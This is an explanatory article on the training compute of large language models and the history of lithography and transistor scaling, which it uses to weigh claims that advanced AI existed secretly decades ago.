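# Three decades of computing hardware behind large neural networks, and what they imply for claims of very early advanced AI

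## What training a neural network requires, and what is claimed about early AI

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Training sets these numbers by running examples through the network, measuring the error and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in this way to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Researchers trained small networks as early as the 1950s. Large ones are recent, and the usual explanation is that nobody had the chips to train them before. Some writers dispute this history, claiming that advanced AI existed in secret decades ago or that old machines could have run it. The dispute depends partly on how much arithmetic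 a network needs and how fast the machines of a given year could do it, both of which anyone can calculate.

### The arithmetic inside a network

A network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Every output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with the parameters as the weights. A layer with 1,600 inputs and 1,600 outputs has 1,600 × 1,600 weights, which form a grid, or matrix. To process one token, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total, so each weight requires two operations. Each addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

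During training the computer handles many tokens at once, so the lists of inputs stack up into a second matrix, and nearly all the work is multiplying one large matrix by another. This matters for chip design because the computer can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for many tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, typically used batches of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens each, about half a million tokens per step.

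These products dominate the computation in the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. If the internal lists have width *d*, a standard layer contains four *d* × *d* matrices for attention (the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens) and two matrices four times that size for the feedforward step, which gives 12*d*² parameters per layer. GPT-2, released by the company OpenAI in 2019, has 48 layers of width 1,600, so these matrices hold 12 × 48 × 1,600², or about 1.47 billion, parameters. Attention also compares tokens with one another without using parameters, but by Kaplan and colleagues' formula this adds only about 5 per cent to the computation for a network of this shape processing 1,024 tokens. The comparisons take a smaller share in still larger networks, and *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) reports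 that above 100 billion parameters the feedforward layers take the vast majority of the compute.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a network once. For language models there is a simple rule for it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition just described, which carry a token forward through the network to a prediction. The other four belong to the backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change the parameters. For each weight matrix, it calculates two more products, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to find the adjustment for each weight. Each product takes about as many operations as the forward step. Running a trained model requires only the forward step, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

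GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers gives an estimate of the computation used in training, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate excludes the comparisons between tokens, which according to the paper typically account for less than 10 per cent of the total in models of this kind.

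Researchers still use the rule in 2026, with two amendments. The first is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so only the parameters in that part count. *UberWeb* (2026) lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thirtieth of what the full parameter count would suggest. The second amendment is for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model writes answers and is rewarded for good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter to generate each token of an answer, 2 more if a reference copy of the model scores it, and 6 to train on it, for a total of 8 or 10 instead of the usual 6.

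### From operations to time

A count of operations does not fix how long they take. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introduction to the subject from 2021, compares the count to a distance: the length of the trip depends on the vehicle. For computers the relevant speed is FLOP/s, operations per second. (Many authors write "FLOPS" for either quantity, and readers regularly mistake one for the other.) A manufacturer quotes the peak speed, which a chip reaches only if all its arithmetic circuits are busy all the time. They seldom are. The circuits wait for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips, and the share of peak speed that a training run really achieves is its utilisation. So:

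time = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

A thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would complete GPT-3's training compute in about nine days at 40 per cent utilisation, or 36 days at 10 per cent. The formula assumes that the chips can hold the model in memory and exchange results quickly enough to work as one machine, which is doubtful for older hardware. Even in 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had to change their training method for models above a billion parameters because the usual one needed too much memory.

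One can also reverse the formula to estimate training compute from the chips used and the hours they ran. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a research institute's survey of more than 120 systems, did this where it could not count operations directly, and often had to assume a utilisation of 10 per cent. Any error in that assumption changes the estimate in proportion. The European Commission has given a worked example for companies that must report under the EU's AI Act. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, close to half the speed Nvidia advertises for 16-bit arithmetic.

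Both methods cover only the final training run. Epoch AI left out trial and failed runs because developers rarely report them, so developing a new model takes more compute than its final training run, by an unknown factor.

### How a chip comes to be

The speed in the formula comes from chips, and making a chip takes many steps. Engineers first design the circuit, and software turns their description into a layout of transistors and wires. A mask maker copies each layer of the layout onto a plate called a mask. In the factory, or fab, a lithography machine uses light to project the mask's pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Chemical steps then etch the pattern or add material, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into individual chips, tests them and mounts the good ones in packages that connect them to power,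 memory and other chips. Anyone who wanted better chips than those on the market would have needed better tools for at least one of these steps.

### Four yardsticks

"Advanced AI" is too vague to compare with a machine's speed, so this section defines it by four amounts of training compute. The last column of the table shows how long a machine would take to perform each amount at a sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, after all losses.

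| Yardstick | Training compute | Basis of the figure | Time at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 10²¹ FLOP | known size, inferred length of training | 12 days |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | published by OpenAI | 10 years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | outside estimate | 630 years |
| Recent frontier models | 10²⁶ FLOP and above | mostly outside estimates | 3,200 years or more |

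GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs from a prompt. A reasonable estimate of its training compute is 10²¹ FLOP, though this could be off by a factor of a few in either direction. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) put the training text at 28 billion tokens, and a single pass through it would take 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. But developers at the time often trained on the same text several times. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to GPT-2's size on a slightly extended version of the text, and their standard schedule ran to 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes. At GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, that schedule would take 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

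The compute figure for GPT-3 is the best supported of the four. OpenAI published its calculation and, according to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), also measured the total. The model could attempt many language tasks from a few examples in the prompt, without retraining. Its training compute is close to 10²³ FLOP, the level above which a model that generates language, images or video will usually count as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

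OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. Outsiders commonly use a figure of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as in the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. For a sense of the scale of 10²⁶ FLOP, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) is useful. It found that developers had been using too little text for the size of their models, and demonstrated this with a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At the same ratio of twenty tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

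These numbers measure the computation used in training, not the ability of the resulting model. Qwen3-1.7B, a small recent model in *UberWeb*'s list, took 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That is more than GPT-3 took, even though Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth of the parameters, because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The figures are also not minimums, since each model was trained with the methods of its day and a better method would have needed less computation.

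### Three claims about earlier AI

Claims that advanced AI existed earlier than the public record shows differ enormously in the hardware they would require.

The boldest is the **secret-programme claim**, that a state or a private group had advanced AI decades ago and hid it. In *Sick of the 2022 Origin Myth*, a long essay on a personal blog, McGill (2026) calls today's language models "the public face of capabilities developed across seven decades of deliberate investment" and says governments disclosed them only when competition forced them to. McGill traces machine intelligence back to Greek clockwork, but also names hardware, including the supercomputers of the American national laboratories and networks of computers brought together by cryptocurrency. In an older example, the journalist Michael Ruppert alleged in NEXUS (2000) that the CIA, the FBI and parts of the National Security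 Agency had added artificial intelligence to PROMIS, a case-management program for prosecutors from the 1970s. He cited confidential documents that placed much of the work at the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories. He did not say how large the AI component was or what kind of program it was, and in the 1980s "AI" usually meant hand-written rules. According to The Black Vault, an archive of released government records, the Justice Department concluded in 1994 that there was no credible evidence of improper distribution of the software, but that finding did not concern AI.

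With OpenAI's methods of 2020, training GPT-3 within a year takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s of delivered speed, or 3 × 10¹⁶ of peak speed at one-third utilisation. GPT-2 takes about 3 × 10¹³ delivered, and a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in total takes 3 × 10¹⁸. A secret group could have reached such speeds with chips far ahead of the market, which would have required its own hidden supply chain from design to packaging, or with a huge number of ordinary chips and the power to run them. It would also have needed hundreds of billions of tokens of digital text. In *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs*, a LessWrong discussion about the American government today, one respondent argues that data centres, fabs and spending on this scale are hard to hide. The respondent grants that the American military did have a large lead in most high technology in 1960 or 1970, so a secret lead is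 not absurd in itself.

The **old-machines claim**, which involves no secret, holds that the computers of the past would have sufficed had anyone known the right method. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", took this view in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers that he kept revising into the 2000s. He thought the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough, but that people didn't know how to program them.

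This claim requires a better method running on hardware that existed at the time, and the yardsticks can be used to estimate how much better. A machine that sustained 10⁸ FLOP/s, roughly the class of a supercomputer of the late 1970s, would deliver about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in ten years. To match GPT-2 on that machine, a method would have to cut the training compute by a factor of about 30,000. Matching GPT-3 would require a factor of about ten million. McCarthy might well have rejected the comparison, because he was thinking of a program that people would write, which needs no training run. Such a program still has to run, though, and the program and its data have to fit in memory. A network of GPT-2's size would take about 30 seconds per token on that machine and occupy about 3 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Theoretical estimates of the necessary computing address the separate question of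 whether intelligence could come in a much smaller form.

The last claim, the **hidden-deployment claim**, is that capable AI was in wide but secret use a few years, rather than decades, before the public saw it. Its best-known form is the dead internet theory, which a user called IlluminatiPirate set out in a 2021 forum post. According to the theory, programs have displaced most human activity on the web, and the American government is using AI to deceive the world's population. *The Atlantic* covered it in September 2021 under a headline that dated the internet's death to five years earlier, in about 2016. Supporters cite a 2016 report by the security firm Imperva, which attributed 52 per cent of the visits in a large sample of web traffic to automated programs. A program can fetch pages without a language model, so the traffic figure alone is not evidence about AI hardware. Fortune (2024)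 reported a milder case, in which American intelligence agencies were using generative AI from about 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. According to the same article, Microsoft offered GPT-4 for top-secret networks only in May 2024, and it was still not accredited for classified work.

Suppose the programs of 2016 were writing fluent text and produced a billion posts a day of 100 tokens each. A model of GPT-2's size uses about 3 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, so the posts would take 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, or a steady 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A model of GPT-3's size would need 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At either size, less than two weeks of posting would use as much compute as the training run, so the size of the machine required would depend more on the volume of text than on the training.

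## The manufacturing record: lithography and its optics

How fast a chip can do this arithmetic depends largely on how many transistors fit on it, and that depends on how fine a pattern lithography can print. Lithography is also unusually well documented. Manufacturers announce their machines by model, with a date and a stated resolution. These records show roughly when anyone could first print a given pattern in quantity, and the secret-programme claim has to be consistent with those dates.

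### How a pattern reaches the wafer

Photolithography goes back to two American firms, Fairchild Semiconductor and Texas Instruments, in the late 1950s, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a policy brief from a Georgetown University research centre. VerWey compares the process to developing a photograph. The wafer's coating, called photoresist, becomes easier (or, in some versions, harder) to dissolve where light strikes it. The lithography machine finds alignment marks from earlier layers and moves the wafer into position under a lens, which shrinks the mask's pattern, usually to a quarter its original size. The image covers only a few square centimetres, so the machine shifts the wafer and repeats the exposure until the wafer is full.

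A developing liquid then washes away the soluble photoresist and leaves a stencil. The manufacturer etches away material through the gaps in the stencil or adds something there, such as metal or atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The manufacturer then strips the remaining photoresist and begins the next layer with a fresh coating and a different mask. Each of the dozens of patterns has to line up with the ones below it to within a small fraction of the finest feature, so a machine needs accurate alignment as well as a sharp image.

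### The limit on fineness

Light spreads out when it passes through a narrow gap, which limits how small a pattern any lens can print. Engineers state the limit for a set of parallel lines. The distance from one line to the next is the pitch, and half of it, the half-pitch, is roughly the width of one line:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses on the wafer. It equals the sine of half the cone's angle times the refractive index of the medium between lens and wafer, which is 1 for air. The factor k1 covers everything else: the direction of the illumination, the mask design, the photoresist and how tightly the manufacturer controls the process.

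Geometry prevents k1 from going below 0.25 in a single exposure. The lines on the mask split the light into separate beams. One continues straight, and the nearest side beams leave at an angle whose sine, at the scale of the printed image, is the wavelength divided by the pitch, so finer lines spread the side beams wider. At least two beams must meet at the wafer to recreate the lines, because a single beam would light it evenly. If the light arrives head-on, the lens catches a side beam only when wavelength ÷ pitch is no greater than NA, so the smallest half-pitch is 0.5 × wavelength ÷ NA. Engineers tilt the illumination so that the straight beam enters at one edge of the lens and a side beam at the opposite edge. The two beams can then be twice as far apart, which reduces the smallest half-pitch to 0.25 × wavelength ÷ NA.

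The table applies the formula to four generations of machine. The half-pitches are those the machines achieve in practice, and k1 is calculated from them. The figures of 13 and 8 nanometres for the two kinds of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*.

| Light | Wavelength | NA | k1 | Half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury lamp, mid-1990s | 365 nm | about 0.6 | 0.58 | about 350 nm |
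| Laser with water immersion, 2007 | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.27 | about 38 nm |
| EUV, in products from 2019 | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.32 | about 13 nm |
| High-NA EUV, in products from 2026 | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.33 | about 8 nm |

The half-pitch fell by a factor of 9.2 between the first row and the second. This is the product of a factor of 1.9 from the shorter wavelength, 2.25 from the larger aperture and about 2.2 from the lower k1. A pattern that shrinks by a factor of 9.2 in both length and width takes up about one eighty-fifth of the area. Transistors did not shrink in exact step with the finest printable line, but better printing made a reduction on this scale possible in about twelve years.

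A larger numerical aperture (NA) keeps the image sharp over a smaller range of heights. This range shrinks roughly with the square of NA, so going from 0.33 to 0.55 at the same wavelength leaves only about 36 per cent of it. The wafer then has to be flatter and the photoresist thinner. This is one reason manufacturers raised NA in small steps over decades, although the benefit had long been obvious from the formula.

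### From lamps to lasers, and from steppers to scanners

When the Dutch company ASML, now the largest maker of lithography machines, started in 1984, the industry used 436-nanometre light from mercury lamps. It later moved to 365-nanometre light from the same lamps, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman 2022), ASML's own account of its work. Mercury lamps give off much less light at the shorter wavelengths that would have come next. Dimmer light requires a longer exposure, so a fab finishes fewer wafers per hour and earns less.

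The replacement was the excimer laser. An electric discharge forces two gases that do not normally combine, such as krypton and fluorine, into a molecule that falls apart within nanoseconds and gives off a flash of ultraviolet light. Krypton fluoride emits at 248 nanometres and argon fluoride at 193, both in the deep ultraviolet (DUV) range. IBM researchers printed patterns with excimer lasers in 1982. Chipmakers began using 248-nanometre light in volume production in the second half of the 1990s and 193-nanometre light in the early 2000s.

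The change of laser also required new lenses and photoresists. Ordinary optical glass absorbs light at these wavelengths, so lens makers turned to very pure fused silica. With essentially one material, they could no longer combine different glasses to cancel colour errors, so the laser had to emit an extremely narrow band of wavelengths. The old photoresists responded too weakly, but IBM had developed a type in which light releases a little acid, and each acid molecule sets off many reactions while the wafer bakes.

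Lithography machines also changed how they exposed the wafer. A stepper projects the whole image at once, so its lens has to be nearly perfect across the whole field. A scanner lights only a narrow slit and moves the mask and the wafer past it in step, so its lens has to be nearly perfect only within the slit. That made larger apertures practical and allowed a larger field, which sets the maximum size of a single printed chip. In 2001 ASML added a second wafer stage. ASML's *History* describes how this lets the machine measure and align one wafer while it exposes another.

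Much of the improvement in k1 came from software that distorts the shapes on the mask so that the blurred image on the wafer comes out as the designer intended. The calculation for a whole chip is very large, and computers built with each generation of chips helped to do it for the next.

### Water immersion and repeated exposures

In air NA cannot exceed 1, and the best dry lenses reached about 0.93. In the early 2000s the industry planned to shorten the wavelength again, to 157 nanometres, but this required lenses of calcium fluoride, a crystal that proved hard to grow without flaws. It turned out to be easier to put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 for 193-nanometre light, which raises the possible NA above 1. The light's effective wavelength in the water is 134 nanometres, shorter than the 157 nanometres the industry had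 been struggling to adopt.

The difficulty was keeping the water under the lens free of bubbles while the wafer moved rapidly back and forth. ASML dates its first immersion machine to 2003, its first for volume production to 2006 and its first with an NA of 1.35 to 2007. Little further improvement was possible after that, because the NA cannot exceed the refractive index of the water and k1 was already close to 0.25. At exactly 0.25 the formula gives 36 nanometres, only slightly better than the 38 that the machines achieved.

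Chipmakers nevertheless printed finer patterns with the same light by building up a dense pattern in several rounds. The simplest method is to print and etch every second line, then print the remaining lines in the gaps with another mask. A cleverer method needs only one fine exposure for the lines. The manufacturer prints lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each. Either method can halve the pitch, and repeating the film method halves it again.

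The limit of 38 nanometres therefore applies to a single exposure. Going beyond it requires more exposures, which take more time and masks and introduce more errors, because each one can be slightly misaligned with the others. VerWey reports an ASML estimate that a 7 nm-generation chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV. (The "7 nm" is only a name. The finest wires in such a chip have a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres.) ASML has an interest in the comparison, since an EUV machine costs far more than a DUV one, but the industry agrees that repeated exposures are slow and expensive.

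### Mirrors, vacuum and molten tin

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the 193 nanometres used in immersion lithography. The first EUV machines had only a quarter of the numerical aperture that immersion machines had reached, which offset part of this advantage, but they could still print lines about three times finer.

Almost every material absorbs this light, including glass and air. Even a lens thin enough to let some of it through would hardly bend it, because the refractive index of all materials is close to 1 at such wavelengths. So the machine uses mirrors in a vacuum. An ordinary polished surface reflects almost none of the light that strikes it head-on, so each of the main mirrors carries several dozen pairs of extremely thin layers, usually molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between layers reflects a little, and the makers choose the layers'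 thickness so that these reflections add up. The mask has to be a mirror as well. According to Hofman, the vacuum was also a large problem, because many materials give off vapour in it, which restricted the materials engineers could use and how they could clean them.

Even a good EUV mirror loses about 30 per cent of the light. After eleven reflections, a realistic number for the path from source to wafer, about 2 per cent remains. This is why source power became a serious obstacle.

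The source that finally worked fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres across, through a vacuum chamber every second. A laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens it into a disc, which makes a better target, and the second turns the disc into a plasma that Hofman describes as 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The plasma emits EUV light, and a large curved mirror collects it.

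ASML's target was 250 watts, or 5 thousandths of a joule of usable light from each droplet. At that power a machine could expose 125 wafers an hour. With a tenth of the power, the image would be just as sharp, but each exposure would take about ten times as long, and a fab would need several times as many machines for the same output. For most of its history, EUV was a laboratory instrument because its light sources were too weak for factory use. DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* gives 230 wafers an hour for the current model and 260 for one due in early 2027.

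### From the first images to the first products

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, reported the first EUV images in 1986, but his audience did not believe him. In the same year, staff at AT&T's Bell Laboratories proposed a similar idea to the US government. VerWey writes that the reviewers thought nobody would ever need to print features of 0.1 micrometres on silicon. The chip industry began printing smaller features than that in the early 2000s.

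Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed a complete system in 1988, and Intel approved $200 million for EUV research in 1992. But in 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to succeed DUV, behind methods that used X-rays, electrons and ions. By then the Department of Energy had stopped funding its national EUV programme. Intel responded by forming a consortium, EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to the government laboratories and paid the whole cost of their EUV work. ASML joined in 1999, and the consortium hoped to have a machine on the factory floor in 2004.

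ASML shipped the first prototypes of its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines in 2006, to research centres in Belgium and New York State. A year earlier, a conference speaker had predicted that nobody would ever make money by printing a wafer with EUV. A pre-production machine reached Samsung in South Korea in 2010. ASML's Japanese competitor Nikon gave up on EUV the following year. In 2012 ASML raised money from its customers, with $4 billion from Intel and $1 billion each from Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms. The first products with EUV-printed chips, two Samsung phones according to Hofman, went on sale in 2019, 33 years after the first EUV images and nine years after the pre-production machine.

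A programme with more money, or less concern for profit, might have been somewhat faster, because part of the delay was economic. VerWey notes that the success of immersion and other extensions of DUV made EUV less urgent, and DARPA, the American military research agency, ended its own lithography programme in 2005 after spending about $1 billion over 14 years. The year 2019 was therefore not the earliest date physically possible. But Intel kept funding EUV even through the slump after 2001, and the source still fell far short of what a factory needed. Saving several years seems plausible, but saving decades would have required solving the problems with the mirrors, the masks and the source in the 1990s, when the leading researchers on three continents were still working out whether EUV was the right method.

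### A machine from five thousand suppliers

About 5,000 companies supply the parts of an EUV machine. VerWey counts 100,000 parts, 3,000 cables and two kilometres of hose. The machine weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in 40 containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML reportedly makes only 15 per cent of it. The mirrors come from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany. The light source comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. To use the machine, a fab also needs blank masks, which VerWey traces to two Japanese firms, and special photoresist, most of which also comes from Japan.

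This network also developed in the open. Researchers published papers, filed patents and, from 1999, met at an annual international workshop where the American, Japanese and European consortia compared results. VerWey reconstructed the history largely from a technical handbook that the participants wrote. Under the one explicit provision for military use, the Department of Energy kept the right to use the consortium's EUV inventions for defence without paying royalties. That right covered inventions, and the best machine the consortium had produced when it closed in 2004 was a prototype.

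### High-NA EUV

The newest machines keep the wavelength and raise the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. ASML shipped the first in 2023, and Intel announced in April 2024 that it had assembled one, weighing 165 tons, in Oregon. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) puts the price at $380 million, and other reports round it to $400 million. In 2001, ASML was quoting $15–20 million for a future EUV machine.

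Intel is the first company to sell high-volume processors printed partly with High-NA EUV lithography. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), a press release of 15 July, says Intel uses High-NA for specific layers of some of its Panther Lake laptop chips. The release calls these layers "dual-qualified". According to The Next Web's *ASML's $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors*, this means Intel can also print them on standard EUV machines, so the chip does not depend on High-NA. Intel has since reported more than a million wafers processed with High-NA, but that total includes machine tests and research.

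Other manufacturers plan to adopt High-NA later. Samsung plans to use it for memory chips by 2028, according to a joint announcement with ASML (ASML, 2026). Its rival SK Hynix has the same target year, according to a Korean news report (박 and 황, 2026). TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips, confirmed in a separate announcement that it intends to start in 2030 (ASML, 2026).

A High-NA machine with today's masks exposes only half the usual area at a time, so makers of very large AI chips would have to join two exposures or divide the chip into smaller pieces. ASML and TSMC want to solve this with masks twice as long, and aim for a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033.

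Manufacturers still use older wavelengths of light because only some of a chip's layers need the finest patterns, and the rest can be printed more cheaply. In the third quarter of 2026 ASML sold 17 EUV machines, 85 DUV machines and 19 that use the 365-nanometre wavelength of the early 1990s, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*.

### Which light printed the chips behind the yardsticks

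VerWey writes that all of today's most advanced AI chips rely on EUV, but earlier large neural networks did not need it. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, before any product with an EUV-printed chip was on sale. It trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, which dates from 2017 and so must also have been printed with DUV. The V100's finest wires have a half-pitch of about 32 nanometres, slightly finer than a single immersion exposure can print.

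GPT-4 is less certain because OpenAI has not described the hardware. Outside accounts usually name Nvidia's A100, from 2020, which TSMC made with its 7 nm process. The original version of that process used only DUV, and a later version used EUV on a few layers. Nvidia appears to have used the original. If so, and if the outside accounts are right, DUV was enough even for GPT-4. EUV came in with the A100's successor, the H100 of 2022, so it is relevant only to the most recent models in the table of yardsticks.

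The optics used to make GPT-3's chips were essentially those of 2007, with repeated exposures added, which moves the relevant date back. A sceptic of the standard history could fairly ask why large networks did not arrive sooner after that. Lithography alone does not explain the delay, because transistors, chip designs and budgets also had to change.

### What a hidden chip programme would have needed

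The constraint is much tighter for the 1990s, when factories printed lines of about 350 nanometres, ten times wider than the V100's. But laboratories had long been drawing finer features with electron beams, which mask makers also used routinely. With an unlimited budget, a secret programme could have used such beams to write its chips directly onto the wafer.

An electron beam is slow because it draws the pattern point by point. Research equipment could plausibly have a beam current of 10 nanoamperes and use a coating that needs 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre. At those values, writing one layer over half the area of a 200-millimetre wafer, the large size of the 1990s, would take between five and six days. If ten layers had to be written this way, one machine would finish six or seven wafers a year, with room for perhaps 170 chips of the V100's size in total.

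About 240 V100s have the peak speed needed to train GPT-3 in a year, and two machines could in principle write that many. In practice, most of the chips would fail. Manufacturers learn to make large chips that work by running thousands of wafers, finding the defects and adjusting the process, which a programme with a dozen wafers a year could not do. The programme would also have needed a chip design and transistors small enough to benefit from the finer lines. The lithography record therefore makes a hidden supply of such chips in the 1990s very unlikely, but does not quite exclude it.

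China offers a more recent comparison. The Dutch government has blocked exports of EUV machines to China since 2019, so Chinese firms make advanced chips with repeated DUV exposures, which costs more. 박 and 황 cite a *Financial Times* report that China was still testing its own advanced DUV machines in September 2026. China is a large state with ample money and a strong motive, and it knows from published work that the machines are possible, yet it is still trying to catch up with a technology that others put into volume production in 2006.

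The lithography record can't show what anyone did with chips that were already on the market. From 2017, an intelligence agency could have bought V100s like any other customer and kept secret what it ran on them, without leaving any trace in that record.

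## The manufacturing record: transistors, density and the cost of fabs

Finer printing helps only if the smaller transistors still work as switches. For about three decades, each reduction in size made transistors switch faster and use less power. By the mid-2000s, shrinking alone no longer gave both benefits, and manufacturers had to change the transistor's materials and later its shape. Each change required years of research and a more expensive fab.

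### The transistor and Moore's law

A transistor on a modern chip is an electronic switch. A short channel connects two regions of silicon, the source and the drain. An electrode called the gate sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer. When the voltage on the gate rises past a threshold, the gate's electric field draws charge into the channel and current can flow. Below the threshold, the current almost stops. A handful of transistors can combine two binary digits, and a few thousand can multiply two numbers, so the number of transistors on a chip limits how many multiplications it can do at once.

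Moore's law is an observation about how that number grew. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reasoned from cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the price of the silicon and the package over more of them, but a more complicated chip is more likely to contain a defect, so at any given time some number of components gives the lowest cost for each. Moore, who ran research at Fairchild, put that number at about 50 in 1965 and said it was doubling every year, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, recalled that he had only extended a line through a few points, the first being a single transistor from 1959. The forecast nevertheless held up well, and in 1975 he lowered the expected rate to a doubling every two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy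 because it became the target that engineers had to meet.

Smaller features account for most of the growth in transistors per processor, and larger chips and tighter layouts account for the rest. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, compiled data on 790 processors. In the 25 years after Intel's 80386 came out in 1985, the area of a transistor shrank by a factor of almost 4,000, while the number of transistors on a processor grew by a factor of 16,000.

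### Why shrinking made transistors better

Moore had noted in 1965 that a smaller structure could run faster at the same power per unit of area. The full explanation came from IBM, where Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k. (They must also multiply by k the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct.) The consequences follow in a few steps:

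- **Area.** Length and width both fall by k, so the area falls by k².
- **Current.** The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and charge moves through the channel as fast as before. The channel is k times narrower, so it carries 1/k of the current.
- **Capacitance.** This is the charge the gate holds per volt. It is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulator, which gives 1/k² ÷ 1/k = 1/k.
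- **Switching time.** The charge to be moved is capacitance times voltage, or 1/k². At 1/k of the current this takes 1/k of the time, so the transistor switches k times faster.
- **Power.** Voltage times current gives 1/k² per transistor. Since k² times as many transistors now fit in the same space, the power per unit of area does not change.

This result is called Dennard scaling. Each manufacturing generation usually had a k of about 1.4. The same area then held twice as many transistors, each could switch 1.4 times as often, and the chip gave off no more heat. To test the rule, the IBM group built transistors with k = 5, which cut the channel from 5 micrometres to 1 and the insulator from 100 nanometres to 20. The measured currents fell by very nearly the predicted factor.

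The industry never followed the rule exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues write in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that processors stayed at 5 volts until the mid-1990s to remain compatible with other equipment. The voltage then fell roughly in step with feature size, to about 1.3 volts at the 130 nm generation. Clock speeds rose faster than the transistors alone allowed, because designers divided the work into more and shorter steps. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that without this change, the processors of about 2012 would have run at only around 500 megahertz. These departures from the rule produced more heat, and power per unit of area rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005.

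### Leakage and the voltage floor

A transistor below its threshold still leaks a little current. This leakage falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops further below the threshold, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size. The 1974 paper pointed out that this behaviour does not scale, but it mattered little while thresholds were high. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, equate a tenfold difference in leakage with about 100 millivolts of threshold in a hot chip. Lowering a threshold from 0.5 volts to 0.2 would therefore increase the leakage a thousandfold.

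A lower limit on the threshold voltage also limits how far the supply voltage can fall, because a transistor switches slowly unless its supply is well above the threshold. At the 90 nm generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage had become a significant part of total power. Engineers could keep shrinking transistors, but they had to give up most of the voltage reduction. The table compares the two cases, assuming that speed still rises by a factor of k in both.

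| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | 1/k² | 1/k² |
| Switching speed | k | k |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | k² |

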